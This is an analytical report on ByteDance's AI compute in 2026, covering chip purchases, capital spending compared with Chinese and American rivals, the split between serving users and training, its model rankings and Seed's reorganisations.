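The size of the run is unknown. The reports don't identify the chip or give the number ByteDance used, the number of tokens processed, or the training time. They also omit how often chips failed and how the cost compared with Nvidia's. The claim doesn't cover the main models behind Doubao. ByteDance says the experience will help with larger training runs on the next generation of Chinese chips, which suggests that this run was smaller than the company will eventually need.

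Training the leading model in the earlier example, which took about 100 days on 20,000 H100s, would require about 40,000 Ascend 950s to finish in the same time, assuming they also reached a third of their peak speed. That is nearly five SuperPoDs, or an eighth of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei could supply one such cluster, but supplying one to each large developer would leave few chips for anyone else. Citic's forecast that Chinese chips will meet the needs of more large models in 2027 is too vague to contradict this.

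### ByteDance's own chips

ByteDance is a major customer of Chinese chipmakers and also designs its own chips. According to Liu, it bought tens of thousands of processors from Iluvatar CoreX at a favourable price. Chen (2026) reports in *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker* that ByteDance planned to buy at least 50,000 of the chips for inference.

Much less is known about ByteDance's in-house AI chip. *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance planned to introduce a new CPU early in 2027, and that Qualcomm, an American chip company, was helping it speed up development and secure foundry capacity. A CPU is a general-purpose processor that runs a server and coordinates its AI chips. *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely* (Udinmwen, 2026) instead describes the project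 as an AI accelerator that could be ready within months. Chen's article cites people familiar with the project, so the Qualcomm chip is more likely a CPU. ByteDance has a separate AI chip team, but its progress is unclear.

The November rule is a problem for both projects because ByteDance is headquartered in China and would need a licence for an advanced chip from TSMC or Samsung. Qualcomm's involvement may not help, because TSMC now also checks orders that Chinese companies place through intermediaries. SMIC is the obvious alternative, but ByteDance would have to compete for capacity there and find HBM for an AI chip.

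Shi Yunfeng, who runs ByteDance's AI chip team, has submitted his resignation, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s AI chip chief has submitted his resignation, report says* (2026). AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that ByteDance still plans to spend more on its own AI chips while continuing to buy from Huawei and Cambricon.

### How Beijing steers demand

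The Chinese government has several ways to push companies towards domestic chips besides limiting imports of the H200, including barring them from buying certain other chips. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China barred large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, from buying or testing the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, according to Windows Central's *They're nanoseconds behind us*.

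The government has more control over projects it helps pay for. In November 2025 Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Regulators also ordered sites less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.

State-owned telecom companies place large orders. On November 20, 2026, China Mobile began a purchase of 52,160 AI cards for large linked systems, about 2.5 times as many as in its first round, 吕 reports. That number is about 3.5% of the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. China Telecom is seeking 5,248 AI servers and related equipment for up to 25.8 billion yuan (about $3.8 billion).

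Such orders give chipmakers a reason to invest in new production, but they can't quickly relieve the HBM shortage. Until supply increases, cards sold to China Mobile leave fewer for ByteDance and Alibaba to buy, although China Mobile may rent out some of its capacity.

AsiaOne reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have responded to Washington's limits on overseas rentals by moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic chips, even though Chinese factories can't keep up with existing orders.

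## What the Chinese companies spend and how they divide their computing power

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are on course for combined capital expenditure of roughly $100 billion to $140 billion in 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to $725 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 凤凰网's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026). The Chinese range is wide because ByteDance publishes no regular accounts, and reports of its 2026 budget run from about $30 billion to $70 billion. The Chinese companies get less computing power per dollar than the American ones.

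### Capital expenditure in 2026

| Company | Period | Capital expenditure | In US dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 2025 | about 150 billion yuan | about $21 billion | Press reports |
| ByteDance | 2026 | more than 200 billion yuan | about $30 billion | Press report, May 9 |
| ByteDance | 2026 | up to about 470 billion yuan | up to $70 billion | Press report, May 27 |
| Alibaba | April–September 2026 | 118.2 billion yuan | about $18 billion | Company results |
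| Tencent | January–September 2026 | 166.2 billion yuan | about $25 billion | Company results |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta combined | 2026 | – | up to $725 billion | Plans reported in August |

The Alibaba figure comes from 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, and the Tencent figure from 东方财富网's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026). If Tencent spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its total for the year will be about $37 billion. Alibaba would spend about $35 billion in a full year at its recent rate. Together, the three Chinese companies would spend about a fifth as much as the four American companies if ByteDance spends $70 billion, or about a seventh if it spends $30 billion.

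Whether ByteDance outspends its Chinese rivals in 2026 therefore depends on which report is right. At 200 billion yuan, it would spend less than either Tencent or Alibaba. Its lead in 2025 was much clearer. Alibaba put about 120 billion yuan into AI and cloud infrastructure in the four quarters to September 2025, and Tencent spent a total of about 60 billion in the first nine months of that year.

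Tencent's spending has since jumped from 13 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025 to 81.4 billion a year later. The earlier figure was unusually low. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* reported that a chip shortage was limiting Tencent's growth in mainland China at the time.

### ByteDance's changing plan

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance had a preliminary plan to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026, including about 85 billion on AI processors. Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* (2025), which relays the report, adds that the company could spend far more if it got access to more advanced chips.

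By May 9, 2026, ByteDance had raised its planned capital spending for 2026 by at least 25%, to more than 200 billion yuan, according to Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*. One of Feng's sources attributed the increase to the company's growing commitment to AI and the rising price of memory chips. ByteDance had also set aside a larger share of the budget for Chinese chips.

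Bloomberg first reported the $70 billion figure on May 27, in a story that Bloomberg Law carries as *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026). Its sources said ByteDance was discussing spending "as much as" that amount, so the figure is the top of a range, not an approved budget. According to 凤凰网, the company was still considering it in August and had also discussed $100 billion for 2027 if business conditions stayed good.

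It's unclear whether these sums cover the same things. Feng describes the 160 billion yuan as AI spending, while Pandaily describes it as total capital spending, mostly on AI. Bloomberg's figure is for capital spending overall. Bloomberg described $70 billion as more than double the 2025 total, but it would be more than triple the $21 billion in the earlier reports, so Bloomberg may have used a larger 2025 total that included spending the other reports left out. The reports could still describe a single budget, since "more than 200 billion yuan" is a minimum and "as much as $70 billion" is a maximum.

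Some of the money will do little for ByteDance's AI models. In Brazil, a local operator is building a data-centre campus whose long-term cost could approach $40 billion. TikTok's Brazilian business says the site will serve only the TikTok app and won't train AI models, according to 陳 (2026), in *張一鳴下重本了！字節跳動猛砸400億美元蓋資料中心 巴西園區獨供TikTok*. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* lists a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland. Projects like these take years, so their total costs aren't comparable with a single year's budget.

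ByteDance can probably afford to spend $70 billion. It made about $50 billion in profit in 2025, which Bloomberg's sources said would pay for much of the spending. Profit then fell to $20 billion in the first half of 2026 as AI investment rose, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026) reports that the company has since arranged to borrow $29.6 billion from a group of banks.

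Its listed rivals are also under financial strain. Alibaba sold HK$80 billion of new shares in August to pay for AI, and from July to September it spent 34.5 billion yuan more on running and expanding its business than the business brought in. Tencent went from 58.2 billion yuan of net cash at the end of June to 13.7 billion yuan of net debt three months later.

### Why a yuan buys less computing power in China

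ByteDance's original chip budget of 85 billion yuan was worth about $12 billion. That would buy almost 490,000 H100e at $25,000 per H100, or about 165,000 at the roughly $74,000 per H100e that Huawei was quoting for its Ascend 950DT in September 2026.

Scarcity accounts for much of the difference. Chinese companies can't freely buy Nvidia's best chips, so Huawei can charge a high price for a slower one and still sell all it makes. Companies that import an H200 have to pay the 25% American tariff.

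Memory has become more expensive for everyone, but Chinese chipmakers are also short of HBM because of export controls. A bigger budget may buy no more computing power. If ByteDance's equipment prices had risen by 25%, the increase from 160 billion to 200 billion yuan would have bought no additional equipment. Alibaba said its capital expenditure rose 60% in the September quarter partly because of component prices. It was also buying more CPUs to run AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects equipment to stay expensive through 2027 and become much cheaper in 2028, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026).

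Weaker chips raise other costs too. A company needs about two Ascend 950s to do as much arithmetic as one H100, and each chip needs its own server slot and network links. The company also has to pay engineers to adapt its software.

### What cheap electricity can offset

China generates about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than twice as much as the United States. Even if all 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's count were in China and each used about 2.1 kilowatts, as in Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, they would need only about half a percent of China's electricity. A Chinese company can therefore make up for slow chips by running more of them, as long as it can get them and connect the site to the grid.

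Cheap electricity also helps offset the higher running costs. An Nvidia server uses up to about 1.3 kilowatts per H100, so electricity for the Huawei site would have to be about 38% cheaper for the two electricity bills to match. The discount needed is probably smaller, because the Nvidia figure leaves out cooling. It would be larger if the comparison were with Nvidia's newer, more efficient systems.

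But electricity is a small part of the total cost. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 2.1 kilowatts running non-stop would cost about $1,840 a year, or $9,200 over five years. The difference in purchase price between an H100 and the equivalent in Ascend 950DTs is about $49,000, so even free electricity would offset less than a fifth of it. Cheap power in Inner Mongolia also doesn't lower the cost of chips rented in Malaysia.

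### Serving users or training models

Doubao processed more than 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, 陳 reports. ByteDance's daily total had been just over 30 trillion the previous October, when Google's was 43 trillion, according to Goldman Sachs figures in Pandaily. The Doubao figure probably includes tokens processed for ByteDance's cloud customers as well as for people chatting with the app.

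A comparison with training gives a sense of how heavy this load is. By the earlier rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter for each token in training, two in inference), pre-training on 200 trillion tokens takes as much arithmetic as serving Doubao's customers with the same model for

(6 × 200 trillion) ÷ (2 × 180 trillion per day) ≈ 3.3 days

The size of the model cancels out in this comparison. If Seed's experiments and other research took nine times as much computing power as the final training run, as Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 suggests, the whole programme would use about as much as a month of serving customers. ByteDance probably answers many requests with models much smaller than the largest it trains, so several months is a more realistic figure. Either way, inference takes a substantial share of computing power at a company with this many users.

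More efficient software and hardware offset only part of this growth. Lau says computing efficiency in training and inference is doubling every year. If ByteDance's efficiency has improved at that rate, a sixfold rise in tokens over eight months would still have almost quadrupled the computing power it needs.

The number of users is a poor guide to how much computing power an AI service needs. Tencent says that WorkBuddy, its AI assistant for office work, has just over 10 million daily users and processes more than 100 trillion tokens a day, or around 10 million per user. Agents like WorkBuddy use so many because they repeatedly reread documents and their own earlier steps.

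Companies can also lose money serving users. Alibaba's AI laboratory and applications business lost 10.5 billion yuan in the September quarter, partly because of the growing cost of inference for its Qwen app. Tencent also sells computing power to outside customers. It allocated more of its chips to them in the same quarter, and its cloud revenue rose 35% from a year earlier. Those chips earn money immediately, but Tencent can't use them to train its own Hy models.

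One option is to serve users with Chinese chips and save the Nvidia chips for training. Tencent's managers say that Chinese chips already run its smaller Hy4 flash model efficiently, with far higher output than they expected a year ago. They are less optimistic about training. Lau said that American restrictions could delay Tencent's next generation of models.

### How American companies divide theirs

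Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much computing power the largest American companies give to frontier AI. It doesn't separate training from inference, but it shows how much goes to other businesses.

Google says about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers and companies using its Gemini models. The rest goes to its AI laboratory Google DeepMind and to internal uses such as recommender systems. Epoch AI's best guess is that work on DeepMind's models, including inference, takes slightly less than half of Google's total. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that Meta split its computing power about equally between frontier AI and recommender systems, although it has since shifted more towards frontier AI.

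Meta is the closest comparison for ByteDance, since both earn most of their money from feeds and advertising. If Meta still used half of its 2.3 million H100e to rank posts and adverts at the end of 2025, that would be more than 1 million. ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate was only 30,000 for all recommender systems in China combined. That estimate seems likely to be too low, although Chinese companies may instead need far less computing power to rank videos. If it is too low, ByteDance has much less left for Seed than its purchases suggest.

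OpenAI and Anthropic have no social network or large cloud business to supply, so they can devote nearly all their computing power to their own models. Comparing total spending therefore overstates how much computing power ByteDance has for its own models relative to theirs.

### Paying for rented computing power

Capital expenditure leaves out most rented computing power, which companies normally record as an operating cost. This omission matters even for the large groups. Tencent's free cash flow, the money left after investment, was minus 69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026. It would have been plus 16.9 billion without prepayments for computing power, so the prepayments were about 86 billion yuan, more than the quarter's capital expenditure. Tencent counted them in its operating cash flow, which suggests much of the money was for rented capacity.

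ByteDance rents most of its data-centre buildings, so it can spend a larger share of its capital expenditure on chips and servers than a company that builds its own. It pays rent in addition to that capital expenditure.

Start-ups without their own data centres rent computing power from cloud companies, either by the hour or on longer contracts, and pay for it with money from investors and customers. When Alibaba or Tencent buys shares in a start-up that rents from its cloud business, part of the investment can return as revenue.

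Renting lets a start-up train a large model without first buying thousands of chips, but it is expensive. At the late-November price of $7.19 an hour, one B300 would cost about $63,000 a year to rent. Per unit of arithmetic, a year's rent is slightly more than the purchase price of an H100, though the rent also covers the building, power and maintenance. The training run in the earlier example, for a model the size of Qwen3.8-Max, would cost about $150 million. If research and experiments cost nine times as much as that run, the total would be about $1.5 billion.

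OpenAI pays for computing power in the same way, but on a larger scale. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and testimony from the company's president that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. The company could therefore spend more on renting computing power than either Alibaba or Tencent spends on capital expenditure.

### The revised budgets for 2027

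After Washington restricted overseas rentals in November 2026, the large Chinese companies began revising their budgets. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. It may now give Chinese suppliers up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware, two people told Reuters in the report carried by AsiaOne. If it loses access to Nvidia altogether, it will give those suppliers most of the money.

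Half of 30 billion yuan would buy about 60,000 Ascend 950DT cards at September's price. That is nearly a fifth of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and Tencent is only one of the companies competing for the cards. Tencent may also buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker in which it has invested. Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware abroad, and will direct some of that money to T-Head. None of the companies has decided how much spending to move, because they don't yet know how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

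Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors on November 19 that the company may also scale back its long-term plan for 20 gigawatts of data centres, and its total investment with it, according to AsiaOne. If those data centres used as much power per H100e as Huawei's Inner Mongolian site, 20 gigawatts could run about 9.5 million H100e, almost eleven times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. More efficient chips would raise that number. Alibaba would have found it very hard to fill that much capacity without American chips.

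Despite the lower long-term target, Wu also said that Alibaba's investment would peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, 饶 reports. He expects cash flow to turn positive again in the second half of 2028, as the supply of T-Head chips grows.

Three of Reuters' sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, and one expects Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said two weeks earlier that cash spending would stay near its peak through 2027. Tencent may have changed its plans since then, or the source may be using a different measure, because capital expenditure and the cash payments for it can fall in different quarters.

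If spending falls, the reason may be a shortage of chips rather than less demand for computing power. Chips were hard to get in the third quarter of 2025, and Tencent's capital expenditure that quarter was 24% lower than a year earlier.

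## Where ByteDance leads its Chinese rivals and where it trails

ByteDance leads its Chinese rivals in chatbot users and video generation, and probably in chips. In language models, however, several companies with much less computing power were ahead of it by the end of 2026.

ByteDance's case for an overall lead looked strongest early in 2026. In March, Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) described it as China's most aggressive investor in AI and reported that it had bought more GPUs, the processors used for AI, than any other Chinese company. ByteDance had also set aside 5 billion yuan (about $700 million) for AI research and for hiring AI specialists. Doubao had 227 million monthly users in December 2025, more than any Chinese rival, and in February ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, which makes videos of almost cinematic quality. These strengths reinforce one another, since Douyin sends users to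 Doubao cheaply and researchers who want to run large experiments go to companies that have the chips.

Caixin's *Why ByteDance Matters More Than DeepSeek in the Global AI Race* (2026), a January commentary by the technology writer Yu Dawei, cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that ByteDance might be only six months behind the frontier. But most of the evidence in both articles concerns resources and customers, and it doesn't establish that ByteDance had China's best language model.

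### Chips and users

ByteDance's lead in chips is plausible but hard to measure. In Caixin's comparison of Nvidia's customers, only Microsoft had bought more chips than ByteDance. That count may overstate ByteDance's computing power, because many of the Nvidia chips sold to China were slow H20s. In August 2026, 陈 and 高 also reported in *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，张一鸣：不蒸馏、别被Coding这种短期热点影响* that ByteDance had more AI chips than any other Chinese company. Tencent's jump in spending during the year may have narrowed the lead since then.

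Doubao's lead in users is much clearer. It had 172 million monthly users in September 2025, compared with DeepSeek's 145 million. *ByteDance reorganizes for AI and bets on homegrown models* (Lucia, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm QuestMobile that Doubao had 419 million a year later. Its daily users grew from just over 100 million in December 2025 to more than 200 million in August 2026.

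This is good evidence that ByteDance can distribute a chatbot and keep people using it, but weaker evidence of the model's quality, because someone who asks Doubao for a recipe or chats with it by voice rarely needs the best model available. Office work is more demanding, and ByteDance doesn't have the same lead there. It released Doubao Work, an AI office product built around its workplace app Feishu, in August. By November 18 the product had more than 8 million daily users, fewer than Tencent's WorkBuddy.

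### Video generation

ByteDance's best claim to technical leadership is its video model, Seedance. In 2025 most companies making video models thought more pre-training would bring little improvement, so they concentrated on post-training. ByteDance's Seed team put more money and computing power into pre-training and spent almost a year refining the result. Seedance 2.0 has 200 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. 陈 and 高 report that people in the industry soon regarded it as the best video model in the world. Kuaishou, a Chinese competitor, had also tried to train a larger video model but gave up partway.

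Seedance's sales support that reputation. Lucia reports that Tencent, a rival of ByteDance in AI, is one of Seedance's three largest Chinese customers. About half of Seedance's revenue comes from abroad, and ByteDance now earns more from selling access to the model than from its own apps that use it.

ByteDance's lead in video has also brought problems. Hollywood companies objected when users made videos with recognisable characters, and ByteDance halted Seedance 2.0's global release in March to strengthen its safeguards. Growth then slowed in the second quarter as demand from makers of short dramas levelled off. Seedance 2.5 came out on July 31, a few weeks late, and doubled the length of a single clip to 30 seconds. A tester for 钛媒体's *Seedance2.5来了，字节能打败自己吗？* found the clips steadier but still weak on detail.

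### Language and coding models

Seed released its main language model, Seed 2.0, in the same month as Seedance 2.0, to a much cooler reception. According to 陈 and 高, managers praised it at first because it coped well with the surge in Doubao's users over the Lunar New Year holiday. But Anthropic was winning programmers and business customers with models that were good at writing code. Zhipu's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 were already clearly better at coding than Seed 2.0. ByteDance and other large Chinese companies realised that they had missed the start of an important market.

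ByteDance released Seed 2.1 on June 23. A headline on the page of DoNews' *视频生成大模型 Seedance 2.5 将于 7 月初发布* (2026) described it as equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three abilities. But on August 6, ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, told employees that Doubao didn't stand out in coding, according to 智东西's *曝字节训10亿参数大模型，或超Mythos 5，张一鸣、梁汝波先后发声* (2026). *梁汝波挂帅Seed* (李, 2026) reports that Liang also said leading language models from abroad had pulled further ahead. About three weeks earlier, Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which several independent evaluations had placed close to the best closed models from abroad.

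ByteDance had planned to release Doubao 2.2 in August 2026 but postponed it. People close to the company said Seed wanted more time for pre-training and post-training to improve the model's coding, tool use and agent abilities, according to IT之家's *消息称字节跳动豆包大模型2.2将推迟发布，原计划8月推出* (2026). One of Seed's main goals was to make an impact in coding comparable to GLM-5.2's and Kimi K3's by the end of 2026. ByteDance still hadn't released Doubao 2.2 as of December 7.

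In early December the independent testing company Artificial Analysis ranked MiniMax-M4, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4 Max as the three best Chinese models, according to 字母榜's *梁汝波捶碎了字节AI的部门墙* (2026). The top three included no model from ByteDance or DeepSeek, so the ranking puts ByteDance behind MiniMax, Moonshot and Alibaba but doesn't show how it compares with DeepSeek. MiniMax's position is the most surprising, because it had no training clusters of its own at the start of the year.

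A general ranking combines many tests and may not match what Doubao's users care about. But on November 12 ByteDance also began letting customers of its Doubao Work product choose rivals' models, adding Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. This is further evidence that ByteDance's own models fall short for some kinds of work.

*字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) reports that Zhu Wenjia, a ByteDance Seed executive who works on post-training, said on December 3 that there was still a clear gap with laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, had told AI staff in November that the company could compete with those two but would match the frontier in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. That doesn't necessarily conflict with Hassabis's estimate of a six-month gap, because a company can stay six months behind for years. The Information's *ByteDance CEO Takes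 Direct Control of AI Division* describes ByteDance as also trying to catch up with its Chinese rivals Moonshot and DeepSeek.

### Revenue from businesses

ByteDance sells its models to other companies mainly through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. The available revenue figures cover different things:

| Business | Period | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano Engine | 2025 | about 15 billion yuan ($2.1 billion) |
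| Volcano Engine | 2026, internal target | more than 40 billion yuan ($5.9 billion) |
| Doubao Work, business customers | November 2026, annualised | more than 2 billion yuan ($300 million) |
| Zhipu | August 2026, annualised | more than $1 billion |
| Moonshot | August 2026, annualised | more than $300 million |

An annualised figure assumes that current recurring sales continue for a year. Volcano Engine also sells ordinary cloud services, so not all of its revenue comes from AI. Volcano Engine is still much larger than Zhipu or Moonshot, but both start-ups have built substantial businesses, largely because of their coding models.

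陈 and 高 report that Volcano Engine has about half of China's market for access to AI models. According to a Yicai headline, however, the research firm IDC in October put Alibaba Cloud first in the market for language models sold as a service, with 46.6%. The two figures probably cover different markets, since together they would leave almost nothing for other companies. IDC's category covers language models, while Volcano Engine earns much of its model revenue from Seedance. ByteDance may therefore lead in sales of AI models overall while trailing Alibaba in sales of language models.

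Token figures show the same dependence on video and images. Doubao's models processed 120 trillion tokens a day in March and 180 trillion in June, but ByteDance had planned for 250 to 300 trillion by then. More than half the tokens came from Seedance and the image model Seedream. ByteDance's language models therefore processed fewer than 90 trillion a day in June, whereas Tencent's WorkBuddy alone was processing more than 100 trillion by November.

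### A larger model and more data

ByteDance's main response is to train a much larger language model. On August 6, 陈 and 高 reported that it was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters. Xiang Liang, who runs the Seed group that builds base models, would lead the work. The next day the Financial Times reported that ByteDance was already pre-training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters, according to 凤凰网科技's *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026). Kimi K3, the largest model a Chinese company had released by then, has 2.8 trillion.

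The two sizes are compatible, since one is a minimum and the other a maximum. The Financial Times' sources said ByteDance would decide the final size later. The reports disagree more about whether the project is still under discussion, and so might never start, or is already in pre-training and using thousands of chips.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how many chips it might need. Suppose the model has 10 trillion parameters and activates the same share of them per token as Qwen3.8-Max, about 4%. It would then use about 400 billion parameters for each token, and training it on 200 trillion tokens would take

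6 × 400 billion × 200 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁶ operations

ByteDance would need about 46,000 H100s running at a third of their peak speed to finish training the model in six months. The 36,000 B200s it planned to use in Malaysia could finish in less than four months, but it isn't known where the training is taking place. Holding the finished model in memory at one byte per parameter would take 125 H100s, compared with 30 for Qwen3.8-Max.

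ByteDance probably doesn't have the 200 trillion tokens that Seed attributes to the leading American laboratories. Zhu said that was several times what Chinese companies have, according to the published text of the speech. Bloomberg's account of Zhang's November meeting describes Seed's data as orders of magnitude smaller than that of leading rivals, according to *张一鸣：字节有能力与 Anthropic 和 OpenAI 竞争，但追平前沿最早要到 2029 年* (杨, 2026). Zhu's claim is easier to believe, because two orders of magnitude would leave ByteDance with 2 trillion tokens, less than a seventh of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024.

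With 50 trillion tokens, the training run would need only a quarter as much computing power, but a model that large would learn much less than it could. Zhu likewise said that a bigger model is worth training only with far more high-quality data. ByteDance is therefore building its own systems for producing and filtering data, and buying data it can legally use. In August it also brought scattered data teams together in one department, according to 字母榜.

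Coding data is a particular problem because the most useful records show how programmers and agents work through real tasks. ByteDance can get some of these records by having its own engineers use its models. In July it also moved Feishu's product team into Doubao and merged Feishu's sales staff with Volcano Engine's. Zhang told Seed that combining these businesses would give the company an advantage in computing power and data.

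### The reorganisations of Seed

Seed has about 1,000 researchers and engineers, according to 中财网's *字节跳动AI高层大改组 梁汝波掌舵加速追赶OpenAI* (2026). It has always been separate from ByteDance's other businesses, and its head reports directly to the company's top management. Since early 2025 it has had a long-term research group, Seed Edge, whose members don't have performance reviews.

In August 2026 Seed created four new departments for its language models. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) lists one for pre-training data, one for large-scale reinforcement learning (training by reward) and two for post-training. One post-training department works on agents for business use, the other on chat for consumers. The change broke up teams organised around text, images and other kinds of data, according to 每经网's *梁汝波亲自挂帅大模型！字节跳动，组织架构调整*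 (2026).

It was also a move away from one of ByteDance's oldest habits, setting several teams to work on the same problem and backing the winner. The company did this when it launched three short-video apps, including Douyin. The approach is affordable when each team needs only engineers and some advertising, but it is a poor way to train a model that occupies tens of thousands of chips, and Seed's leaders have been trying to end it.

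On December 8 Liang took charge of Seed. Wu Yonghui, who came from Google DeepMind in February 2025 and became head of Seed that October, is staying and now reports to Liang, according to 信報's *字節跳動CEO梁汝波親自執掌AI部門* (2026). Xiang, Zhu and several other Seed managers who had been below Wu now report to Liang too.

Liang told staff that the broader reason for the change was that all of ByteDance's main businesses turn computing power into intelligence, so the company should build the necessary technology once and share it, according to Yicai Global's *China’s ByteDance Restructures Content Platform Teams to Cope With Fierce AI Competition*. ByteDance therefore merged the engineering and algorithm teams of Douyin, TikTok and several other apps.

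Commentators disagree about what this means for Wu. Huxiu's *梁汝波亲自下场，字节大换血* (2026) treats it as a demotion, probably because of Seed's weak results. 字母榜 argues that Wu's job had come to require more authority than a department head has. ByteDance has to divide its chips among Seed's training runs, Doubao's users and the recommendation systems behind its video apps, and the head of Seed could control only Seed's share.

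Both explanations could be true, but the new reporting lines fit the second one well. The merged algorithm team, which runs the recommendation systems, now reports to Liang too, so one person can move chips from video recommendations to Seed. Alibaba had made a similar change in March, when its chief executive, Eddie Wu, took direct charge of its AI businesses.

### Why the largest budget has not produced the top-ranked model

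Serving Doubao's users takes chips away from training, but this seems too small a burden to explain why ByteDance trails Moonshot. 字母榜 cites an estimate that running the Doubao app cost tens of millions of yuan a day in May. At 50 million a day, that would be about 18 billion yuan a year, less than a tenth of the smaller figure reported for ByteDance's 2026 capital expenditure. ByteDance also has to run Seedance, its cloud business and its recommendation systems, but the 36,000 B200s it planned to use in Malaysia would have more than four times the computing power of the 8,000 Blackwell chips Moonshot was trying to rent in Europe. A shortage of computing power better explains why ByteDance trails OpenAI than why it trails Moonshot.

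ByteDance's refusal to use distillation probably matters more in its competition with Chinese rivals. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026) reports that Zhang told Seed in July that it wouldn't use the technique to improve its models, and accepted that it might fall behind Chinese rivals for a while. Zhu says that adding a few trillion tokens of good distilled data improves a model quickly. If other Chinese developers do this and Seed doesn't, they will have better models for a time, even if their research is no better. But Seed 2.0 was already behind in coding in February, before Zhang's announcement. Refusing distillation also can't explain the gap with American laboratories at the frontier, which have no stronger model to copy.

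ByteDance keeps its main models closed, which seems to have little effect on their rank. The leading American models are closed too, and testers don't need a model's weights to evaluate it. Openness has more effect on a model's influence, because outside developers can adapt an open model and report its faults, and other cloud companies can offer it to their customers. Doubao gets less of this help, although ByteDance's own users provide a great deal of feedback.

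Organisation is a more convincing explanation, partly because ByteDance has spent so much effort trying to fix it. When Seed tried to enlarge the model during training for Doubao 2.0, the training became unstable. People familiar with the work blamed shortcuts Seed had taken in its software during two years of catching up, according to a report cited by 字母榜. Seed's infrastructure team has several hundred people, but they can't stop to rebuild the system because they also have to support video, image and audio models that customers are using all the time.

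Seed seems to have good research ideas. In late 2024 it proposed Hyper-Connections, a design that passes information between a model's layers in several parallel streams instead of one. DeepSeek developed the idea further and used it in V4. Seed also released VeRL, a program for reinforcement learning that many other developers now use. Publishing this work helped Seed's rivals, some of which used such methods to build better language models than Seed's.

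ByteDance also chose different priorities. Its most successful AI product is a consumer chatbot, and Seed 2.0 served the chatbot's users well. Moonshot and Zhipu had no comparable audience and more to gain from programmers. They had a head start by the time ByteDance made coding a priority, gathered the work under one team and hired a DeepSeek researcher to run it. This explanation fits the evidence better than a general shortage of money or talent, because ByteDance did very well in video, where it committed early. Zhang still has reservations about the new priority and has warned Seed against letting coding dictate its plans.

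The larger model could change ByteDance's position, but Seedance's success is only modest evidence that it will, because Seedance's core algorithm team has little more than ten people and a video model needs fewer resources than a language model with trillions of parameters. One person close to Seed compared the new project to gambling. Pre-training usually takes three to six months, so a run that began around August should finish by about February 2027, with post-training still to come. If ByteDance is using chips rented abroad, its suppliers must obtain American licences by February 17, at about the same time.

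## The competition for researchers

ByteDance's chips have helped it recruit senior researchers from other companies, but they haven't stopped its own staff from leaving. About 70 technical employees left its Seed team in the year to April 2026, and nearly 30 of them went to Tencent, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance's Seed team loses 70 staff*. American companies compete for the same people, and the US and Chinese governments have made it harder for them to move between the two countries.

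### Why researchers follow the chips

Researchers usually test an idea for a better model by training one small model with the change and another without it. Most ideas fail, and some work only at a small scale, so progress depends partly on how many tests a team can run. When chips are scarce, researchers queue for them, and managers tend to approve only the safest experiments. Researchers also miss the chance to work on large training runs, the experience other employers want most. Good researchers in turn save computing power by finding more efficient designs and stopping bad runs early.

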